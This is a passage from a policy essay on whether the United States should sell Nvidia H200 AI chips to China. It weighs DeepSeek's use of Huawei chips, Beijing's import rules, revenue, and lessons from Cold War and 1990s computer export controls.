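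DeepSeek has since provided some of the best evidence on this question. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips, and said the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 word fragments, the median wait for an answer to begin was 277 milliseconds, and the model then wrote about 138 fragments a second for each request. Most of the input had been processed before, so the system could reuse stored results.

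DeepSeek put its revenue from running a model on Huawei's chips at 118 yuan per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. By comparison, a Chinese supplier offered Nvidia H800s for rent at 10 yuan per chip per hour. DeepSeek's figure covers only two hours, which it chose itself, but running a model on Huawei's chips evidently can be a good business.

These figures are for inference, and Huawei's chips have a much worse record in training, for which DeepSeek previously had to return to Nvidia's chips. The released code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not abandoned American hardware. But a company that can run its model on either company's chips is much harder to threaten than one that can use only Nvidia's.

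Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. They say DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and Huawei had no leading AI developer to prove that its chips worked, so each company had a reason to help the other. This explanation partly supports the case for selling, because more American chips might have weakened the partnership. But Shan and Patel also mention pressure to build an entirely Chinese system, which would exist even if Nvidia could sell freely.

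Shan and Patel also report that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet their target specifications, so Huawei sells many weaker versions. Chinese companies may therefore stop needing CUDA several years before they can get enough Chinese chips. If so, their remaining dependence would come from Huawei's production problems, and getting more of their programmers to use CUDA would add little to it.

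### Beijing's own restrictions

The Chinese government understands the danger of dependence and has limited its reliance on American chips. In 2025 it told companies not to buy the H20 or the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia product, but did not rule out better chips that China could not yet make, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. That December, the Taipei Times reported on Huang's meeting with Trump and quoted Huang as saying he had "no clue" whether Beijing would accept the H200.

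Beijing partly relented in July 2026. It planned to let leading AI companies buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested (Zafar, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, 2026). Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

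By November about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed people. BIS had approved slightly fewer H200s than that by May. Nvidia's revenue implies that it had sold at most about 130,000, so if the Hong Kong figure is right, Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of those chips as sales.

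Chinese companies wanted more chips. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. The main limit on sales before Nvidia's halt in November was therefore Beijing's permission to import, rather than Nvidia's supply or its customers' demand. An analyst quoted in a Global Times headline in March said Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional", which is hard to reconcile with those prices.

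This policy is close to the best response under Hirschman's theory. Beijing imports American chips where Chinese ones are weakest and reserves much of the remaining market for Huawei, so it gets a good deal of the supply effect while limiting the influence effect. The combination is also bad for Washington, because large training runs are among the few uses for which the PLA can't simply take existing chips from civilian companies.

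However, Beijing does not fully control its companies. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that American rules allow. Supporters of sales can fairly cite these orders as evidence that Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can.

### Taking customers and experience from Huawei

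One argument in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* is that sales would make it harder for Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC to find customers. Fewer customers would mean less money for research and less practice making chips. In a 1994 study of memory chips, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that costs fell by about 20 per cent each time a manufacturer doubled its total past output.

At that rate, Huawei's AI chips would each cost about 14 per cent more to make if imports displaced half of its 2026 output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, so the displacement would cut its two-year total from 2.3 million to 1.55 million. Including chips made before 2025 would make the cost increase smaller. The increase would be a real handicap, but it would not stop a company with strong government support.

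To handicap China's chip industry, imports must also displace Huawei's chips, which for now they hardly do. Sales would slow Huawei substantially only if it had spare chips to sell and Beijing still let Huawei's customers buy American ones.

Supporters of selling also blame the controls for making China determined to produce its own chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* replies that China already has the motive and that American sales would provide the means. The dates support the claim about motive. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips. But a government plan does not by itself persuade programmers to use an inferior product. The controls probably gave Huawei more willing customers, and DeepSeek is the clearest example.

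Huang also worries about Huawei's growth in other countries. In May 2026 he said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology around the world, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Huawei's cloud business has since begun to offer Ascend 950 computing outside China, TechNode reports. But Huawei can't yet fill its orders at home, so each chip it uses abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese customers. H200 sales would ease the shortage in China and could free more of Huawei's chips for export.

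### Something to withhold later

If China comes to rely on American chips, Washington could threaten to stop selling them during a later dispute. Critics reply that China can stockpile chips while it builds its own industry, and will be least vulnerable when Washington makes the threat. Supporters can answer that a stockpile of AI chips soon falls behind. If American computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a Chinese stockpile that matches it today will equal 40 per cent of it after one year and 16 per cent after two.

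Both are right about different uses. An old stockpile of chips helps little in training the most advanced model, but it can keep translating intercepted calls at the same rate for years. The threat would therefore affect Alibaba's plans more than a PLA intelligence unit's.

The closest thing to a test is the H20 restriction of 2025, which Washington dropped within months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip in trade talks, where the United States wanted China to resume exports of rare-earth metals and magnets. If that is what happened, Washington gained leverage by refusing the chips and then offering them, without needing to make China more dependent first. Beijing could also make threats of its own because it controlled rare earths.

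Hirschman expected people who profit from trade to oppose ending it, mainly in the dependent country. With chips, one of the strongest such groups is in the selling country. The January rule followed months of lobbying by Huang, as Reuters reported when Nvidia stopped shipping the H200. The more Nvidia earns in China, the harder it will fight a cut-off and the less Beijing needs to fear one. Nvidia now earns little enough there for the threat of a cut-off to be believable. There is no public sign that Beijing offered anything to restart the shipments, but this is weak evidence about whether the threat gives Washington leverage, because Nvidia gave no reason for stopping and Washington attached no public demand.

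Huang himself has weakened the argument from dependence by saying that China has all the chips it needs. He seems to mean mainly its national security needs, so he can also believe that Chinese companies want more. But then a threat to cut off sales would put pressure on those companies, not the PLA, and Beijing has already shown that it will let them run short of chips.

### The money

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Restricting sales to China has cost American companies money. In the year to January 2025, China and Hong Kong provided about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 13 per cent. After the H20 restriction in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell,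 and AMD expected charges of up to $800 million.

The H200 licences are worth less to Nvidia than they would have been then, because the rest of its business has grown so much. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, the 580,000 or so approved H200s would bring in $14 billion to $20 billion. That is 3 to 5 per cent of a year's data-centre revenue at Nvidia's latest quarterly rate.

| Sales | Revenue | The government's 25 per cent |
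|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| All approved H200s | $14–20 billion | $3.6–5.1 billion |

(The government's share has grown. Under an August 2025 deal described in Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, it was to receive 15 per cent of H20 sales.)

Supporters say the revenue from these sales pays for research that keeps America ahead. A chip costs the same to design however many the company sells, so a bigger market makes research easier to fund. But Nvidia is not short of research money. In the year to January 2025 it spent about $13 billion on research and development and about $34 billion on share buybacks. An extra $10 billion might well go to shareholders too. The argument is stronger for AMD, which has much less revenue to cover its design costs.

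Refusing a sale also doesn't always reduce Nvidia's revenue. When factories are fully booked, Nvidia can use the capacity to make chips for other customers. It loses more on chips that already exist, such as the H200s in Hong Kong, because buyers elsewhere may want newer models.

Nvidia could still sell to China if the H200 were banned. Three Chinese companies have reportedly ordered RTX Pro 5500 cards with a total list price of more than $35 billion, well above the value of all the approved H200s. Nvidia might not deliver them all, and Beijing might intervene. Still, weaker products could bring in most of the revenue while adding less to China's ability to train large models.

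### Older chips for China

Another argument is that the United States can sell its older chips and keep the best for itself. Lutnick made this argument in 2025 for the H20, which he described as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Within five months, the same argument was being made for the H200, which no Chinese company could match. Measured in H100-equivalents, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20.

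The January rule keeps Blackwell chips out of direct sales to China, but any new H200s that Nvidia makes for China can delay Blackwell chips for American customers.

Legal sales of older chips might also reduce smuggling. The high price of H200 servers suggests that more legal imports would cut smugglers' profits on that model. These imports would probably do less to stop the smuggling of newer chips, because some buyers will evidently pay more per unit of computing power to get them. Sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of an H200 server, although a Blackwell chip is only about 2.3 times as fast.

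### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Many of these disputes are about when Huawei will produce enough good chips, whether DeepSeek will train a leading model on them, and whether Beijing will let imports displace Chinese products. The next two or three years should settle much of this. If Huawei still can't meet demand in 2029, the controls will have provided more time than Brookings and Kumar expected. It will be harder to establish whether the controls made Huawei improve faster, because nobody can observe how Huawei would have developed if China had had free access to Nvidia's chips throughout.

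Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Suppose that selling all the approved H200s would earn $20 billion and shorten China's lag in computing power by 2.6 months. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion. The gain would be cancelled if the sale raised the probability of such a war by:

$20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.2 percentage points

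The true break-even point is lower, because making the chips costs money. No intelligence agency can measure such a small change in the probability of war, and supporters can argue that trade would lower it by just as much. People who think a government should not take such risks for commercial gain will oppose the sale, while those who demand evidence of harm before giving up $20 billion will support it.

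Few participants openly defend the second view. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott said that "nothing is more important than national security" (Hendrix), and Huang also put national security first in his written statement. Taken literally, this principle would rule out any sale that helped the PLA at all, however profitable. The administration doesn't apply it that strictly, since it takes a quarter of the proceeds from chips it considers dangerous enough to require a licence.

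## Where the Soviet comparison holds and where it fails

Supporters and opponents of selling the H200 both cite CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that CoCom worked for practical purposes. Lewis, in *H200*, lists controls that backfired and expects controls on AI chips to backfire too.

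In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Galeev and Sastry treat the sale as a failure of allied enforcement. Norway's trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the suppliers kept updating the software until 1984. Lewis, who uses the same case, stresses that Washington then tightened its controls on machine tools and American toolmakers went out of business. Both accounts can be right, although Japanese competition and a strong dollar also hurt American toolmakers in those years.

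Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are more sceptical of CoCom than Galeev and Sastry. They argue that a short list of controlled goods always grows, that smugglers find ways around it, and that lack of access to technology was not why the Soviet Union fell behind. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by AFSA, the association of American diplomats, is more favourable and notes that Moscow lobbied hard against the controls. The lobbying shows that Soviet officials wanted the goods, but it does not show that their armed forces were weaker without them.

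### The two cases feature by feature

The last column is a judgement about how well refusing to sell works now, compared with the 1970s.

| Feature | Soviet Union, 1970s | China, 2026 | Effect on denial today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | A few large computers, each with its own licence | Hundreds of thousands of chips | Less effective against small buyers, about as effective against very large clusters |
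| Buyer's own industry | Many years behind | Good chips, but too few | Less effective, and weakening each year |
| Ties to world trade | Weak | Strong, with control of rare earths | Less effective |
| Leaders in innovation | State institutes | Commercial companies | More effective at first, less effective later |
| Allied cooperation | CoCom, where each member had a veto | No veto, but few countries matter | Little change for chips, less effective for chipmaking machines |
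| Foreign availability | Medium-sized computers only | Huawei's chips, in limited numbers | Less effective for small needs, still effective for large clusters |
| Obsolescence | Computers useful for ten years or more | Chips fall behind in two or three years | More effective for training, little change for routine inference |

In 1976 the US government could assign a panel of experts to a single Cyber 76 computer. Nobody can do that for every server in China, so a military laboratory that wants a few servers has a good chance of getting them. A cluster for training a leading model is harder to hide because it uses so much power. 100,000 H200 chips draw about 70 megawatts, not counting the cooling.

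Strict controls are harder to maintain against China than they were against the Soviet Union because China can retaliate through trade. American companies sold the Soviet Union only $819 million of non-farm goods in 1976, so Moscow had little leverage over them. In 2024 they sold China about $144 billion of goods, and American manufacturers also need Chinese rare earths. Wilse-Samson, in *High Technology Competition*, calls it a paradox that Washington is trying to restrain a rival whose supply chains are intertwined with American industry. Washington's retreat on H20 chip controls in 2025 suggests that China's leverage is real.

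The Soviet Union often failed to use what it imported. Years after Xerox sold it 4,000 photocopiers, a 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand, according to AFSA. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, arms plants, the travel agency Intourist and the Olympic committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. Refusing to sell a machine therefore did the Soviet economy less harm than the machine's speed would suggest. Chinese internet companies would use nearly every H200, so each refusal does China more harm. But these companies also have a commercial reason to find substitutes quickly, as DeepSeek did when it adapted its software to Huawei's chips.

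CoCom closed in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member makes its own export decisions and may sell what another has refused to, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). This freedom matters less for AI chips than it would have for computers in the 1970s, because both leading designers are American. But their chips come from factories abroad, and Galeev and Sastry report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may have made millions of restricted chips for Huawei. Even two million would exceed Huawei's entire output this year.

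Rapid obsolescence helps the side that refuses to sell, because a two-year delay leaves the buyer with chips no longer good enough for the most advanced training. Obsolescence also creates a large second-hand market. In the 1990s, one maker of supercomputers and similar machines said customers removed half of its systems within four years, and makers often lost track of where such machines went next.

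### Foreign availability

Congress first told officials in 1969 to consider foreign availability, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991). Under current American regulations, officials consider whether a buyer can get goods of comparable quality elsewhere, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

The classic argument against export controls is that refusing to sell a widely available product only gives the business to someone else. Kuttner made it in *Industrial Policy in Reverse* around 1990, when the United States still restricted some personal computers. He cited a 1987 estimate that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year. His argument was strong for personal computers, which many countries made, but would have been weak for the Cyber 76, which had no European equal.

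The H200 falls between these two cases. Huawei's next chip may match its specifications, but Huawei makes too few. A PLA unit that needs a few thousand chips for translation can probably use Chinese ones. A company that wants 150,000 good chips for one training run may not find them in China, so the H200 is foreign-available for translation but not yet for a training run of that size.

### Controllability in the 1990s

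The 1990s are a useful test because computers, once rare, became mass-produced goods, as AI chips are now. Seymour Goodman, who had studied Soviet computing in the 1970s, worked with several colleagues on "controllability," their term for how well governments and manufacturers can track and regulate a product's sale and use.

*High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), an American-Russian paper published by the National Research Council, compared how hard it was to track products sold in small and large numbers. Cray Research had just over 300 of its main supercomputers in use, and it was fairly easy to know where each one was. Engineering workstations were much harder to track because manufacturers sold about 500,000 a year. The paper proposed greatly reducing controls on any product once 100,000 units had been sold, unless there were compelling reasons to keep the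 controls. Nvidia now makes 100,000 AI chips in about a week.

A year later, in *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) turned the idea into a method for setting limits on computer speed. They argued that controls make sense only if important military problems need fast computers, a hostile country can work on those problems, and governments can keep that country from getting the computers.

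Their method sets a lower and an upper bound on the speed limit for exported computers. The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that a buyer can get despite the controls, because a stricter limit would burden exporters without stopping anyone. The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding military tasks that the buyer can't yet do, because a higher limit would let the buyer do them. If the lower bound rises above the speed needed for every important task, no limit is worth having.

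The study measured speed in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. It put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 in mid-1995. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000, and a group of operational tasks, such as battlefield surveillance, at about 10,000, so a sensible limit lay between 5,000 and 7,000. The study projected that the lower bound would pass 16,000 before 2000 and recommended a review every year. It also found that the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon could no longer be controlled.

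The Clinton administration based much of its new policy on this study, according to a Georgia Tech summary of *Building on the Basics*. In 1996 it set a limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers in Russia and China but only 2,000 for military ones, which was below the level judged enforceable in the study. Russia then reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Hong Kong dealer allegedly sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military institute without a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the Sun computer was returned to the United States and that Russia moved the IBM computers to a commercial centre.

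| Date | American limit for civilian buyers in China (Mtops) | What buyers could get or build |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,500 | 4,000–5,000 by mid-1995 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | About 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 (forecast) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | About 70,000, by linking ordinary computers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | About 190,000, from a popular server with 32 processors |

The limit had been 195 in 1992, so it doubled about once a year for a decade. The equivalent threshold for AI chips has risen more slowly. BIS set it at a total processing performance of 4,800 in October 2022, and the January 2026 rule allows case-by-case sales up to 21,000, a doubling about every 18 months.

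### How clusters overtook the limits

A cluster is a group of computers that work together over a network. Anyone could buy the computers and network equipment, and much of the software was free. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops when the limit was 28,000. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. GAO called the control system ineffective. Officials and industry experts told GAO that network equipment would be extremely difficult to restrict because factories around the world made it.

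Clusters did not replace every fast computer. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had found that the links between a cluster's machines were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer. A cluster was excellent for many separate problems, such as analysing a thousand images, but poor for forecasting the weather, where each part of the calculation constantly needs results from the others. A later GAO report, also called *Export Controls*, warned in 2002 that the new limit of 190,000 would let countries of concern buy computers that they had had difficulty getting, so the old limit had evidently still been an obstacle.

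### Whether AI chips are different

The H200 is as hard to control as a workstation by most of the 1995 criteria. Nvidia began shipping it in 2024, and according to the study, a model would become uncontrollable about two years after launch. The study also listed price as a factor, since products under about $500,000 spread easily because universities and company departments could afford them. An eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $400,000, which is under that limit even before adjusting for inflation.

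But in the 1990s one machine was often enough to work on an important problem, while training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can therefore get individual chips past the controls without supplying enough for a leading developer. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is large, but only about 3 per cent of the American total calculated earlier.

Inference resembles the work that suited clusters. Ten thousand chips can translate ten thousand phone calls without exchanging any data, so export limits on each chip's speed do little to stop a buyer who can get more of the slower ones. The three million RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies reportedly ordered are comparable to the ordinary workstations that made up those clusters.

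Large training runs are more like weather forecasting. Suppose a developer splits a 70-billion-parameter model across eight H200s, with each chip doing part of the work in every layer. For every 8,192 word fragments of training text, each chip calculates for about 1.1 seconds and sends about 75 gigabytes to the others. The H200's direct links carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, so sending takes about 0.17 seconds. It would take 1.2 seconds through an ordinary server slot, which carries about 64 gigabytes per second. With that slower connection, chips that could not calculate while sending would spend about half their time waiting.

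Slower links between chips hinder training but don't prevent it. Engineers can divide the model differently, send data while the chips are calculating, or buy more chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have these slower links.

Memory is a better point of control than the links between chips. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and a shortage of it is Huawei's main bottleneck. No similar group controlled the supply of network equipment in the 1990s. AI chips used for training therefore differ from the clusters of 2000 more because so few companies make a crucial part than because of how the chips are linked.

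### Chipmaking machines and finished chips

The Bucy report treated manufacturing know-how as more important to control than finished products. Goodman, Levin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about computers in 1994, when they called the technology for manufacturing specialised chips a "high control priority".

The arithmetic for AI chips supports them. On Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei's 2028 output using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory could roughly match the computing power of all the chips BIS had approved by May 2026. If foreign machines doubled that output, they would add about as much computing power each year as all the approved chips combined.

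The Soviet comparison fits chipmaking machines better than chips, because the most advanced machines are easier to control. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. It ships roughly 50 a year, each is about the size of a bus, and buyers depend on its engineers for maintenance. By the standards of 1995, these machines resemble Cray supercomputers, while the H200 resembles a workstation.

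But controls on these machines depend on allies. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict sales of the machines, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes. In *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) warn that allies may become less and less willing to help. Controls also cannot undo earlier sales. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made on older foreign machines.

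An AI chip is partly a production tool, because a company can use it to train a model that others can copy without limit. Washington could not take back a published model by cutting off the supply of chips. Bucy's reasoning therefore does not clearly favour selling H200s while withholding the machines that make such chips, a policy much like the American one on computers in 1974.

### Lessons that survive the differences

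A safeguard on a computer does not cover what the computer helps to make. Wallerstein and Snyder report that after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, evidence emerged that its army had used trucks from the Kama River factory to support the invasion. The safeguards on the factory's IBM computer did not extend to its trucks, just as tracking an H200 chip does not control the models trained on it.

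Speed limits also need a rule for changing them. Kuttner wanted limits to rise automatically as products became common, so that exporters would not face obsolete restrictions. But a government official told GAO that an index based on sales would not account for national security. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed an annual review, which has the advantage of comparing what buyers can get with what military tasks require.

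Refusing to sell technology can at best delay a rival, and the side that refuses has to use that time. NATO decided in the early 1950s to rely on better weapons rather than more of them. Wallerstein and Snyder point out that this committed the alliance both to withholding technology and to continually producing new advances. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), the debate about China has also moved from whether controls can contain it to how long they can delay it. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites an argument by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that many decisions about chip controls depend on how soon one expects superintelligence. A lead of several months could be decisive if superintelligence is close, but would matter much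 less if progress levels off.

The United States also never properly measured what its computer sales did for foreign armed forces. In 2000 the president had to tell Congress how raising the speed limits for computer exports would affect national security. Researchers had listed 172 military uses for computers up to the new limit, but GAO found only 22 of them in the president's report, which did not assess the danger from any of them. The researchers had asked American security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which tasks, but received few answers.
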